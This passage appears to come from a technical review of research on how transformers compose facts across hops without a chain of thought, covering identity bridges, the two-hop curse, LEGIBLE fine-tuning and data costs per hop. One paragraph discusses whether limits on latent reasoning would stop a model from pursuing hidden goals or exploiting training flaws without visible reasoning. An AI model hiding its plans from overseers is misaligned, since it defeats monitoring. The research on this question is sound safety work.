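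These models have about 3.4 million parameters and learn sentences in one fixed format, so the size of the effect may differ in natural text. Still, most controlled experiments on two-hop questions, including those of Kohli and colleagues, train the model to predict only the answer. A model that combines facts reliably in such an experiment might not do so if it also had to predict the rest of the text.

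### Teaching the model that Hay is Hay

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data instead of the architecture. Their data has separate sets of subjects, bridge entities and answers. In its basic form, it contains three kinds of examples:

- "Russ", "spouse" → "Hay"
- "Hay", "birthplace" → "Showing"
- "Hay" → "Hay"

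They call the last kind an identity bridge. The training data contains no two-hop questions, so every two-hop question in the test is out-of-distribution in both hops.

Without the identity bridge, "Hay" appears only as an output in first-hop facts and only as an input in second-hop facts, so a model can learn both kinds of facts without connecting the two uses of the name. Lin and colleagues replaced "Hay" in a question about Hay's birthplace with the state that a GPT-2-style model produced for Russ's spouse. Without identity examples, the model could not find the answer.

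With them, even a very simple model can answer the two-hop questions. It adds up the embeddings of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by one matrix. This is equivalent to giving each input token a row of scores for the possible outputs in a table W, then adding the rows for the tokens in the question. The rows for relations mostly select the kind of answer, so "birthplace" favors cities over people. For the model to pick the right city, Russ's row has to favor "Showing", although no training example pairs the two.

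Gradient descent can produce this link because it tends to find a table with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and keeping it small favors rows that share a few common patterns. A simplified part of the table shows the effect:

| Input | Score for "Hay" | Score for "Showing" |
|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 | c |
| Hay | 2 | 1 |

The two 1s come from the atomic facts. The 2 comes from the identity example, because given "Hay" on its own, "Hay" must score at least 1 higher than "Showing". For a 2 × 2 matrix, the nuclear norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. If c = 0, the norm is √8, or about 2.83. If c = 0.5, Russ's row is exactly half of Hay's, so the determinant is zero and the norm falls to 2.5. The table with the smaller norm therefore links Russ to Showing.

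Without the identity example, the score of 2 is not required and can be 0. The lowest norm over all choices of these two scores is then 2, reached when both are 0, so minimizing the norm does not favor adding the link. Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding results for the full table when there is one relation for each hop, under a technical assumption about the solution. The right answer to every two-hop question gets the highest score when there are identity examples and enough entities, but it never does without identity examples.

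In experiments with one relation for each hop, transformers with LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma architectures answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine, and it fell together for a standard GPT-2-style model and the simple additive model. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share that remained intact.

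### Does the identity bridge lead to composition?

Lin and colleagues warn that the simple model's solution is a shortcut, because it links Russ directly to Showing without first finding Hay. With one relation for each hop, every subject has only one possible final answer, so the model can answer correctly without using the fact that the question is about Russ's spouse.

This also explains why accuracy falls with more relations. If the question could be about Russ's spouse, boss or mentor, Russ's row has to favor several cities at once. The row for "boss" cannot single out the right one, because it adds the same scores whether the question is about Russ or Tove. The similar decline in GPT-2 suggests that it relies on the same shortcut, though similar accuracy alone does not prove this.

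The researchers also found signs of direct links in pretrained language models. After fine-tuning the models on single facts, they used prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking for a novel's birthplace instead of its author's birthplace. For questions the models had learned to answer correctly, these incomplete prompts also made the right city more likely.

Stronger weight decay or smaller initial parameters helped the GPT-2-style models with more relations. In these models, the hidden states for "Russ", "spouse" became more like those for "Hay" across the layers, and accuracy rose with this similarity. This looks more like composition, but the main evidence is a two-dimensional plot of hidden states, which does not show that the model uses those states to represent Hay.

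With the identity bridge, ordinary transformers answer questions about facts that they have never used as second hops. This is compatible with the storage explanation, because "spouse" appears only in first hops in this dataset and "birthplace" only in second hops. No fact has to serve in both roles, so the model never needs two copies of one. The experiments therefore test whether the model connects the two uses of "Hay", but provide little evidence about whether it can use one copy of a fact in both hops.

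### When are shared layers enough?

Plain looped transformers learned to combine unpractised facts in Kohli and colleagues' experiments but mostly failed in the two-graph world. The main differences, for models with two loops that train on answers only, are these:

| Experiment | φ | Does Hay serve as a bridge in training? | Passes through the data | Result on unpractised facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
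| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | Almost always | About 7,000 | Succeeds |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | Never | 3,000 | 8.3% |
| *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* | 2 | Never | 3,000 | At most 1.2% |
| *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* | 4 | Never | 3,000 | At most 7.2% |

In the last experiment, the model answered all the unseen questions about the first graph correctly, so it had clearly learned to chain facts through shared layers. But this ability barely carried over to entities that had never been bridges.

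The second condition for Baton is therefore too strict as a general rule. Kohli and colleagues' model succeeds even though it receives the bridge entity as a hidden state. So does the looped model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, whose states for Hay as a bridge entity and as a subject became very similar. With enough suitable practice, a model can evidently learn to produce or accept a usable form on its own. DiscoLoop and Baton supply that form directly, which matters most when the training data gives the model no practice with the entity.

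The storage explanation still explains why ordinary transformers fail. Sharing layers removes the need for a second copy of each fact, but the second lookup still has to recognize Hay when the first lookup produces it. It is unclear which kind of training makes this possible, because the successful experiment had more two-hop examples per fact, used almost every entity as a bridge and trained for longer. Running the two-graph test for 7,000 passes at a φ of 7.2 would show whether a plain looped model can learn to use Hay as a bridge entity without training examples that use it that way.

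## The two-hop curse in fine-tuned language models

Most of the transformers in the experiments so far were trained from scratch. A large language model already stores many facts and probably has some ability to combine them, so it might do better with new facts. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts.

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models on pairs of related facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The models learned both facts but failed completely when asked where Russ's spouse was born, unless they first wrote out "Hay". The researchers named this failure the two-hop curse.

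Some researchers also use the term "two-hop curse" when only one of the two facts is new and the model already knew the other. Models do noticeably better in that case, so failures in the two cases may have different causes.

### 693 invented chains

Each of the researchers' 693 chains links a person to their spouse, and the spouse to a birthplace. For each chain, the researchers wrote four question-answer pairs: one for each of the two facts, one that answers the two-hop question with a chain of thought, and one that answers it immediately. They used templates to word each pair in 30 ways, so that the model would learn the fact and not just one wording of it.

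The model trained on all four pairs for each of the 450 demonstrated chains, but only on the two atomic facts for each of the 243 held-out chains. This gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the atomic facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the middle step. GPT-4o did worse at this than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. Without a chain of thought, all four models performed at chance.

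The models were not close to the right answers. The researchers could measure the loss on any answer for Llama and Qwen, and throughout training it was about the same for the correct cities as for cities shuffled among the questions. The test was also fairly generous, since the prompt included 20 solved examples and Llama and Qwen could choose only among the cities in the test set.

The 450 demonstrations of immediate answers did not help with the other chains. Removing all two-hop examples from Llama's training data left its accuracy without a chain of thought unchanged, at chance.

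Results from small transformers make this less surprising. The held-out questions are out-of-distribution in both hops, and their bridge entities never serve as bridges in training. Ordinary transformers trained from scratch also fail on such questions, however long they train. Llama and Qwen also trained for only one pass through data that stated each fact in 30 wordings, whereas Wang and colleagues' small transformer needed over 1,100 passes to compose even practised facts reliably.

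The choice of names may also have made the task harder. The researchers wanted single-token names, so many are ordinary English words. In one document, View is married to Walking, who was born in Nobody. The model has to learn to treat "Walking" as a person despite what it learned about the word in pretraining.

### Forcing the first hop

Another possible cause is that the model stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. Balesni and colleagues forced it to store them in the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. They already had reason to suspect another obstacle, since the wrong order alone should have left accuracy near 50%. Likewise, small transformers with a copy of every fact in their upper layers still mostly failed when they had practised neither hop.

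In another attempt, the researchers rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in the middle of its computation. They trained it on

total loss = language-modelling loss + c · auxiliary loss,

where the auxiliary loss depends on a hidden state in the two-hop question. In one version, the loss was low if the logit lens read that state as "Hay". In the other, it was low if the state pointed in the same direction as the input embedding of "Hay". The best values of c were 0.01 and 0.1.

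Neither version raised two-hop accuracy. The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions, so the model learned to represent the right bridge entities for those questions. But on the held-out questions, the states remained poor representations of the bridge entity. The model had apparently memorized which name to represent for each training question.

The first hop never worked on the held-out questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the model could have used "Hay" if the first hop had produced it. The auxiliary loss also did not reward the model for using the name in a second lookup.

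### When the two facts appear together

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt. In one experiment, the researchers put both facts from each chain into one training document, such as "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama then answered some of the held-out questions correctly without a chain of thought. It also answered some correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with those of ten other chains in random order.

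These results are not very strong evidence that the model can combine facts from memory. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can find them with attention instead of recalling them. When both are in the same training document, "Showing" appears shortly after "Russ", so the model can learn a direct link between the two.

The researchers tried to make that link harder to learn by putting other text between the facts. Sentences about Russ's height and his love of bouldering made little difference. With the facts of three other chains in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones.

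A shortcut could explain even the result with three other chains. Each document contains four cities, so a model that learned only which cities appeared in the same document as Russ would be right a quarter of the time. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check whether the model prefers Showing to the other three cities.

### One invented fact and one real one

The best evidence that fine-tuned models can compose separately learned facts comes from an experiment the researchers added later. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct facts about made-up people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked who created Nadia's favorite language, which the model could answer only by combining the new fact with what it had already learned about Scala.

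The researchers used 17 such datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 types of two-hop question. The model trained for 20 passes on the first-hop facts alone. It learned over 99% of them and could answer about 65% of direct questions about the real entities. Without a chain of thought, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled ones. Preliminary tests suggested that the changes in learning rate and number of passes, and the lack of paraphrases, did not explain why the model could do this when it had failed on the fully invented chains.

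*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* repeats the experiment and also tests the models before they learn the invented facts. Llama gets 8% of the two-hop questions right before fine-tuning, presumably by guessing common answers, and 17% after. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rises only from 9% to 11%. Composition therefore accounts for about half of Llama's correct answers after fine-tuning, and there is little sign of it in Qwen.

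### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, did not include this experiment. It concluded that language models lack a general ability to do two-hop reasoning without a chain of thought, and succeed only if they have seen the two facts together. The researchers suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A".

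The November 2025 revision has a new title that no longer mentions a curse. The main experiment and its result are the same, but the conclusion is now that language models can definitely do latent two-hop reasoning. The claimed failure is now limited to cases where the tested models learn both facts by fine-tuning and from separate documents.

The change also affects the work's implications for AI safety. In the first version, the researchers argued that a severe limit on latent reasoning would make it harder for a model to pursue hidden goals, because it would have to write out its plans. In the revised version, they are more cautious about using two-hop questions to judge this risk, because a model trying to exploit a flaw in its training may have the relevant facts in its context and not need to recall them. They recommend testing directly whether models can carry out harmful tasks without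 a chain of thought.

The narrower claim also better fits later results with real facts. For example, Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of two-hop questions about such facts without a chain of thought.

### Too few examples?

The remaining failure may be due to training data with too few two-hop questions relative to atomic facts. Each demonstrated chain has two atomic facts and one two-hop question, so φ is 0.5. In small transformers, composition emerged sooner at higher values of φ, and most of the successful runs used a φ of at least 5.

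The incentive to compose is weak because composing saves at most one stored item. To memorize the Russ chain, a model stores three items: who Russ's spouse is, where Hay was born and where Russ's spouse was born. To compose, it needs the first two, and perhaps a second copy of Hay's birthplace in the upper layers. At a φ of 7.2, by contrast, composing cuts the number of items to about a quarter.

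Johnston and colleagues also found that the wrong mix of data can leave very small models stuck memorizing two-hop answers, even though they would do better by composing facts. Balesni and colleagues accept that their low ratio may have been a problem, but point out that the ratio in pretraining data may be no better.

However, more demonstrations alone would probably not have solved the problem. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary transformers failed on questions that combined unpractised facts at every ratio tested. More questions about the 450 demonstrated chains might help the model with those chains but not with the other 243.

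The experiment with Scala is also hard to explain this way, because its fine-tuning data contained no two-hop questions. Pretraining may have supplied the practice. Text that mentions Scala's creator in other words could have trained the model to look up facts about Scala as a second hop, but nothing in pretraining could have done that for Hay's birthplace. The model may therefore need practice with the bridge entities in the held-out chains, which the small transformers also lacked when they trained on two separate graphs.

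### A theorem about separate training

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that a simplified transformer cannot get from A to C by training on A→B and B→C separately. Their model has one layer and reads two tokens, an entity and a relation. After simplification, its prediction depends on a table Y, with a row for each input token and a column for each possible output:

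p(Showing | Russ, relation) = exp(Y[Russ, Showing]) / Σ exp(Y[Russ, x]),

where the sum runs over all M tokens x in the vocabulary. The table starts with zeros everywhere, so every token has a probability of 1/M.

When the model trains on the fact that Russ's spouse is Hay, the entry Y[Russ, Hay] goes up and the others in Russ's row go down slightly. When it trains on the fact that Hay's birthplace is Showing, only Hay's row changes. Neither fact raises Y[Russ, Showing], so the probability of "Showing" given Russ never rises above 1/M, even as the model learns both facts almost perfectly. Zhu and colleagues call this intransitivity.

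The right-hand side of the formula does not include the relation, because only the first token affects this model's prediction. If someone asks for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the model therefore outputs "Hay", the only output it has learned for Russ.

The theorem explains why a model does not automatically learn to answer a two-hop question, because two facts about Russ and Hay do not by themselves create a direct link from Russ to Showing. It is also consistent with the success with shared documents, since Zhu and colleagues note that a model might learn the link if both facts appear in one training sequence. Lin and colleagues reached a similar result for their own simple model, in which the link appeared only after they added training examples that mapped "Hay" to "Hay".

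But a one-layer model cannot do a second lookup after the first, so it could not compose the facts whatever it trained on. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and does not need a direct link if it can retrieve Hay in one layer and Showing in a later one. Zhu and colleagues report that experiments with deeper transformers agree with their theory, but their proof does not cover those models. Nor does it explain why Llama can sometimes connect Nadia to Scala's creator, even though it learned those two facts separately too.

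### Structures that the model already has

To explain that success, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that pretraining leaves a model with parts that can use a new fact, and that fine-tuning only has to supply the fact.

They built two datasets, each of which combines one new fact with one the model already knows:

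- The new fact comes first. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the test asks which language people in his city speak.
- The new fact comes second. The model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and the test asks who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7b only on the new facts, then ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them. The correct answers moved up the ranking in both datasets, so the new fact could serve as either the first or the second hop. The improvement was reliable only at certain learning rates.

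They then looked for three kinds of parts in the model. Informative parts store the new fact. Upstream parts turn the question into something that retrieves it, and downstream parts turn the retrieved information into the answer. To find the informative parts, for example, they estimated how much the correct answer would gain if one part of the original model received its fine-tuned weights:

score of part C = R(with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(original model),

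where R measures how well the model answers, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

When the new fact was the first hop, the informative parts of the network were early and middle feed-forward layers at the position of "John Doe". When it was the second hop, they were late feed-forward layers at the last position. Both results match the usual picture of a two-hop circuit.

Fine-tuning had therefore stored the same kind of fact in both the early and late layers. When the researchers fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use new facts as first hops but not as second hops. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect.

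*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports a similar pattern for AlphaEdit, a method that writes new facts only into early layers. Depending on the model, accuracy is 30% to 58% when the new fact is the first hop, but only 6% to 12% when it is the second.

This differs from the small transformers, which never stored an unpractised fact in their upper layers. One possible reason is that fine-tuning is short and changes all layers at once, so each layer learns part of the fact before any one layer has learned all of it. In a small transformer trained for millions of steps, the lower layers already retrieve the answer, so the upper layers have nothing left to learn from the fact. If this is right, a missing second copy is probably not the main reason for the two-hop curse in large models.

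### Does the order of the training data matter?

Feng and colleagues also ask how pretraining produces these structures. Suppose a model has already learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on text saying that the people in her city speak Japanese. Learning to use the stored fact improves its prediction of "Japanese", so training strengthens the parts of the model that use it. If the text about the language comes first, the model has no stored fact to use and can only memorize the answer.

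If this is right, the model must learn the facts before it sees what follows from them. To test this, the researchers continued pretraining OLMo-7b and three similar models on data in different orders. When all the implications came before the facts, the models did not learn to infer the implications of new facts. The researchers could also transfer the learned structures by adding and subtracting model weights, which made a model predict false implications to match.

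The training order may have contributed to the failure of the invented chains. The model saw the atomic facts and the immediate two-hop answers in the same single pass, so it often had to predict "Showing" for a demonstrated chain before it had properly learned the facts behind it. It could then learn little from that example except the answer. Teaching all the facts first would remove this problem for the demonstrated chains, although their bridge entities would still differ from those in the test.

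Feng and colleagues' account fits the contrast between real and invented facts, but they did not test a chain of two new facts. When only one fact is new, the rest of the circuit is already in place. The model has often had to look up things about Tokyo, so the new fact only has to lead to Tokyo. If both facts are new, each has to work with one the model had not yet learned when the circuit formed. The account does not explain exactly why the two would fail to combine.

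### A name to say or an entity to look up

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a state that makes it output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to recall the birthplace from the word "Hay" in the input. To answer the two-hop question, it must recall the birthplace from the first state instead, and nothing in training ensures that it can.

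Fu and colleagues' looped models and the ordinary transformers in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* both provide evidence for this kind of mismatch in small models.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a single-author preprint, tests the idea in pretrained language models. It uses false facts that replace true ones, such as "Gelato was created in the country of Portugal". The answer to a two-hop question about the capital of the country where gelato originated should then be Lisbon. The main test has 213 questions that start from a new fact and end with one the model had already learned.

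After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B could state the new fact about gelato but still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. When asked for the head of state of a band's home country, it answered "England", the country it had learned the band was from. Models gave the bridge entity itself as the answer in 25% to 56% of their errors, much like the one-layer model in Zhu and colleagues' theorem.

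To find out where the second hop uses its bridge entity, the author applied activation patching to unmodified models. The author ran the model on a neutral sentence, "This is about Portugal", and saved the hidden state at "Portugal". The author then used that state to replace the one at the end of a phrase such as "the country where gelato originated", one layer at a time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the swap worked best in layers 2 to 10. The best layers were similar in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country. Swaps in late layers did not work because the second hop had already started without the right entity.

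The author also blocked later positions from attending to the bridge phrase from a given layer onwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made little difference only when the block started at layer 24 or later. The model therefore starts to read the bridge entity for the second hop fairly early and continues until close to the last layer.

### Repairing the bridge

Plain fine-tuning did little to change the information available to the second hop. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the state at the bridge phrase resembled the new entity more than the old one in 23% of cases before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. The model had learned to say "Portugal", but its state at "the country where gelato originated" usually still resembled Italy more than Portugal.

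Replacing only this state with the original model's state for the new entity restored much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55% in Qwen2.5-7B, and reached 35–45% in Llama-3-8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. These results are close to the models' accuracies on the same kind of questions about their original facts, which were 51%, 43% and 45% respectively. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop therefore still works after fine-tuning if it receives the right entity.

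The paper then builds the repair into training, with a method called LEGIBLE. It adds the following term to the usual loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the state at the end of the bridge phrase, and e is the untouched model's state at the same layer when it reads the name of the new entity. Another term keeps the model from changing what it knows about other subjects. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

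The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. The strict score rejects answers that also name the bridge entity or the old answer:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no fine-tuning | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Original facts, strict score | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| Plain fine-tuning, strict score | 15% | 11% | 21% |
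| LEGIBLE, strict score | 50% | 45% | 53% |

The improvement over plain fine-tuning is large on either score. It also holds for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rises from 38% to 78%. The claim that models compose the new facts better than facts they already knew is less certain, because the models without fine-tuning had only ten tokens to answer and often started writing out their reasoning, while the fine-tuned models had learned to answer briefly.

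### Which form does the second hop need?

The paper's most informative comparison changes only LEGIBLE's target e. Accuracy is only 25% to 27% when the target is the input embedding of the new entity's name, and 22% or 23% when it is the direction that makes the model output the name. Both targets give slightly lower accuracy than plain fine-tuning.

These are close to the two auxiliary losses that Balesni and colleagues tried. Even if their losses had put the bridge entity into the state on held-out questions, the second hop probably could not have used it in that form. In the repeat of the Scala experiment, those losses left Llama's accuracy between 16% and 22%, while LEGIBLE raised it to 49%. When the questions named the real entity, Llama got 67% right.

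The apparent contradiction with the results from looped transformers, where the input embedding was exactly what the second hop needed, comes from where the second hop starts. In a looped model, it starts again from the first layer, which normally receives embeddings. In an ordinary transformer, it starts partway up, where the model has usually already turned the word "Portugal" into a richer representation. In both cases, the bridge entity's representation has to match the one the model would have at that layer if it had just processed the entity's name.

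The input form also fails if it arrives at the wrong layer, so the mismatch is not quite the one between output and input that Balesni and colleagues described.

The findings also partly conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning does store facts in early layers, where they help with two-hop questions. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Feng and colleagues counted any rise in the correct answer's rank, and a model can rank Lisbon higher than before while still answering "Rome". Replacing a fact is also harder than adding one, because the old entity is already there. But the Scala experiment adds facts about people who did not exist before, and plain fine-tuning does poorly there too.

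### Two new facts, or an unfamiliar bridge?

The main experiments in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* don't test the original curse directly, because they use only bridge entities the model already knew, such as countries or authors. LEGIBLE requires known entities because it copies the model's existing representation of them. The unmodified model has a representation of "hay" as a word, but none of Hay as Russ's spouse.

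The experiments differ in two ways at once:

| Experiment | First fact | Bridge entity | Second fact | Result without a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, invented chains | New | Invented | New | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, one real fact | New | Real | Known | About 20% |
| *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, plain fine-tuning | New | Real | Known | About 30% |
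| Feng and colleagues, new fact first | New | Real | Known | Correct answer moves up |
| Feng and colleagues, new fact second | Known | Real | New | Correct answer moves up |

Only the invented chains have two new facts and an unfamiliar bridge, so either could explain the complete failure. If the mismatch explanation is right, the unfamiliar bridge is the more likely cause. The model was trained on text that mentions Finland in many different contexts, so it can probably recognize Finland in several forms, but it learned about Hay from only two facts, one that ends with the name and one that starts with it.

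*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* includes some questions for which both facts are new and the bridge is real. LEGIBLE answers 85% to 89% of these correctly. But the right answer is a word the model has just learned to say, and each case had its own set of added weights, so a model could score well by repeating that word. Plain fine-tuning already gets 81% to 89% on questions that end with a new fact.

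A clearer test would teach one model hundreds of pairs of new facts linked by real bridges, such as "Nadia was born in Finland" and "Finland's new mascot is called Orrin", with the two facts in separate documents. If the model could then name the mascot of Nadia's country of birth, the likely cause of the curse would be unfamiliar bridges. If it still performed at chance, a familiar bridge would not be enough, and the problem would more likely be combining two new facts.

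## What each further hop costs in data and depth

A question can chain more than two facts. "Where was the boss of Russ's spouse born?" needs three, and a model that answers it in one forward pass has to find two bridge entities, the spouse and the boss. Each extra hop adds one lookup. The number of layers a model needs seems to grow slowly with the number of hops, but the number of training questions it needs grows much faster.

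### Ten times as many questions per hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the data and depth needed for two, three and four hops. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert".

The people in the dataset are divided into five equal groups. Each relation links a person to a random person in the next group. Every question starts from someone in the first group, so a fact about someone in the second group is always used at the second hop. Because each fact is used at only one hop, the model never needs to store two copies of it.

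The large dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and the small one has 250 people and 10 relations. Each model trained on all the atomic facts and on a random sample of questions with a fixed number of hops. The base budget is the number of questions in the two-hop training set: 20,000 for the large dataset and 4,000 for the small one. The table shows accuracy on unseen questions as the budget grows. A blank means the dataset has fewer possible questions than that.

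| Dataset | Hops | ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 99.8% | | | | | | |
| Small | 3 | 5.7% | 12.6% | 99.9% | 100% | | | |
| Small | 4 | 4.3% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Large | 2 | 99.9% | | | | | | |
| Large | 3 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 94.6% | 100% | | |
| Large | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 100% |

Picking a random person from the right group would score 1% on the large dataset and 2% on the small one. Accuracy rises abruptly as the budget grows. With four hops on the large dataset, it was 6.3% at 50 times the base budget and 100% at 100 times.

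The large dataset allows 100 × 20ᵏ questions with k hops, because there are 100 people to start from and 20 relations to choose at each hop:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions rises tenfold with each hop, while their share of all possible questions halves. On the small dataset, the number that sufficed rose from 4,000 to 20,000 to 80,000, first fivefold and then fourfold.

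Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three values of k are too few to establish that. They also tested only a few question counts, so the thresholds are known only roughly. On the large dataset, the threshold is between 100,000 and 200,000 questions for three hops and between one and two million for four, so the increase could be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold. They did not test whether fewer than 20,000 questions would be enough for two hops.

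On the small dataset, larger GPT-2-style models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed as much data as smaller ones. Starting from the pretrained GPT-2 did not help either, although that model also represented word order differently. Much larger pretrained models also do worse as hops are added. The three that *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested from memory correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions but at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

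### Why are long chains so expensive?

At the base budget, the training questions use each fact equally often on average, whatever the number of hops. The large dataset has 2,000 facts for each position in the chain, so 20,000 questions use each fact about ten times on average. That was enough for two hops but far too little for four, so differences in how often each fact is used don't explain why longer chains need more data.

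The number of possible combinations is a better explanation. Suppose that Russ's spouse and Pim's boss are the same person. In a two-hop dataset with 20 relations, 20 questions start with each description, and the base budget includes about half of them. About five relations then appear with both descriptions, and the matching answers are evidence that the descriptions refer to the same person. With four hops, 8,000 questions start with each description, but the base budget still includes only about ten. The chance that both descriptions appear with even one identical sequence of remaining relations is around 1 in 80. At 100 times the base budget, they share about 125 sequences. The atomic facts also identify these people, so this overlap is only part of the model's evidence.

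To test why more hops require more data, Yao and colleagues limited how many relations could appear in the first two hops of four-hop questions. When only one relation could appear in each of those hops, the model learned the task with the base set of 20,000 questions. As they allowed more relations, the data it needed rose rapidly. They conclude that the data requirement comes mainly from the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in the chain.

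The test supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same second bridge entity, so the model could learn these 100 links directly and skip a lookup. Fixing the relations would then shorten the chain as well as reduce the number of combinations. The restriction also leaves only 40,000 possible questions, so the base budget covers half of them, as it does for two hops.

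*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* instead measured how the data requirement grows with the number of tokens, n, when the number of hops is fixed. Its questions consist of arbitrary tokens, and random tables determine the result of each hop. The number of training questions needed grew as n^2.26 for two hops and n^2.58 for three. Doubling n therefore multiplied the requirement by about 4.8 for two hops and 6.0 for three, while the number of possible questions rose by factors of 8 and 16. The exponents stayed the same as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

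For two hops, the paper also proves what the exponent should be for a learner that treats two descriptions as interchangeable once it has seen them give the same result in m contexts. Apart from logarithmic factors, the requirement grows as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/m.

The measured 2.26 is close to the 2.25 that this gives for m = 2. With a chain of thought, the three-hop exponent fell to 1.76, and the exponents for two, three and five hops were nearly identical. Writing out the intermediate results turns a long chain into a series of single lookups, which removes the need for most of the extra data at each hop.

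### A failure or a long delay?

Yao and colleagues trained their models for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops on the large dataset. Small transformers can take far longer than that to generalize to two-hop questions, so the low scores in the table may only mean that training ended too early.

The learning curves show that the threshold depends on training time. With three hops on the large dataset, a run with 20 times the base data budget reached 100% by step 5,000, while a run with 10 times the budget had reached only 10%. By step 20,000, the runs with 10 times the budget averaged 94.6%. If the researchers had stopped at step 5,000, they would have concluded that three hops needed twice as much data.

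In 40,000 steps, the four-hop model with 50 times the base budget saw each of its million questions an estimated 20 times, or about 80 times if the reported batch size of 512 does not include gradient accumulation. The two-hop model that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained needed more than 1,100 passes to generalize, so the four-hop model's score of 6.3% is weak evidence of how it would do with much longer training. The failure at the base budget is harder to attribute to short training, because by the same estimate that model saw each question at least 1,000 times and still scored 2.0%. However, models also tend to take longer to generalize when they have less data.

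*Characterizing Pattern Matching* has the same limitation, since its thresholds are measured within 100 passes after the model has fitted its training data. By this standard, two-hop questions with 50 tokens needed about 20,000 training examples. When the researchers trained a model on only 10,000 examples for 50,000 passes, it kept improving on unseen questions, quickly where the training data contained many matching contexts and slowly where it contained few. In a harder task, where one token affects both hops, a model that had failed by the usual standard reached 96% after 36,000 passes.

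The measured thresholds show how much data a model needs to learn within a given training time. With four hops on the large dataset, the models with 50 and 100 times the base budget processed the same number of examples, but only the model with 100 times the budget succeeded. It saw twice as many different questions, each half as often. New questions helped much more than repetitions, but these experiments don't rule out that the smaller set would be enough with longer training.

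### Learning the short chains first

The amount of data needed also depends on the order of training. Yao and colleagues trained a model on 32,000 two-hop questions from the large dataset, then added 100,000 three-hop questions, and finally added 100,000 four-hop questions. It answered 100% of unseen four-hop questions correctly. A model trained for the same number of steps on the same questions, mixed together from the start, scored 3.7%.

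The questions therefore contained enough information to learn four-hop composition, and the second model failed because of how it was trained. The order may not be the only reason, since the learning rate schedule also restarted at each stage. This training method doesn't entirely remove the growth in data either, since it needed 40,000 three-hop questions to solve three hops and 100,000 four-hop questions to solve four.

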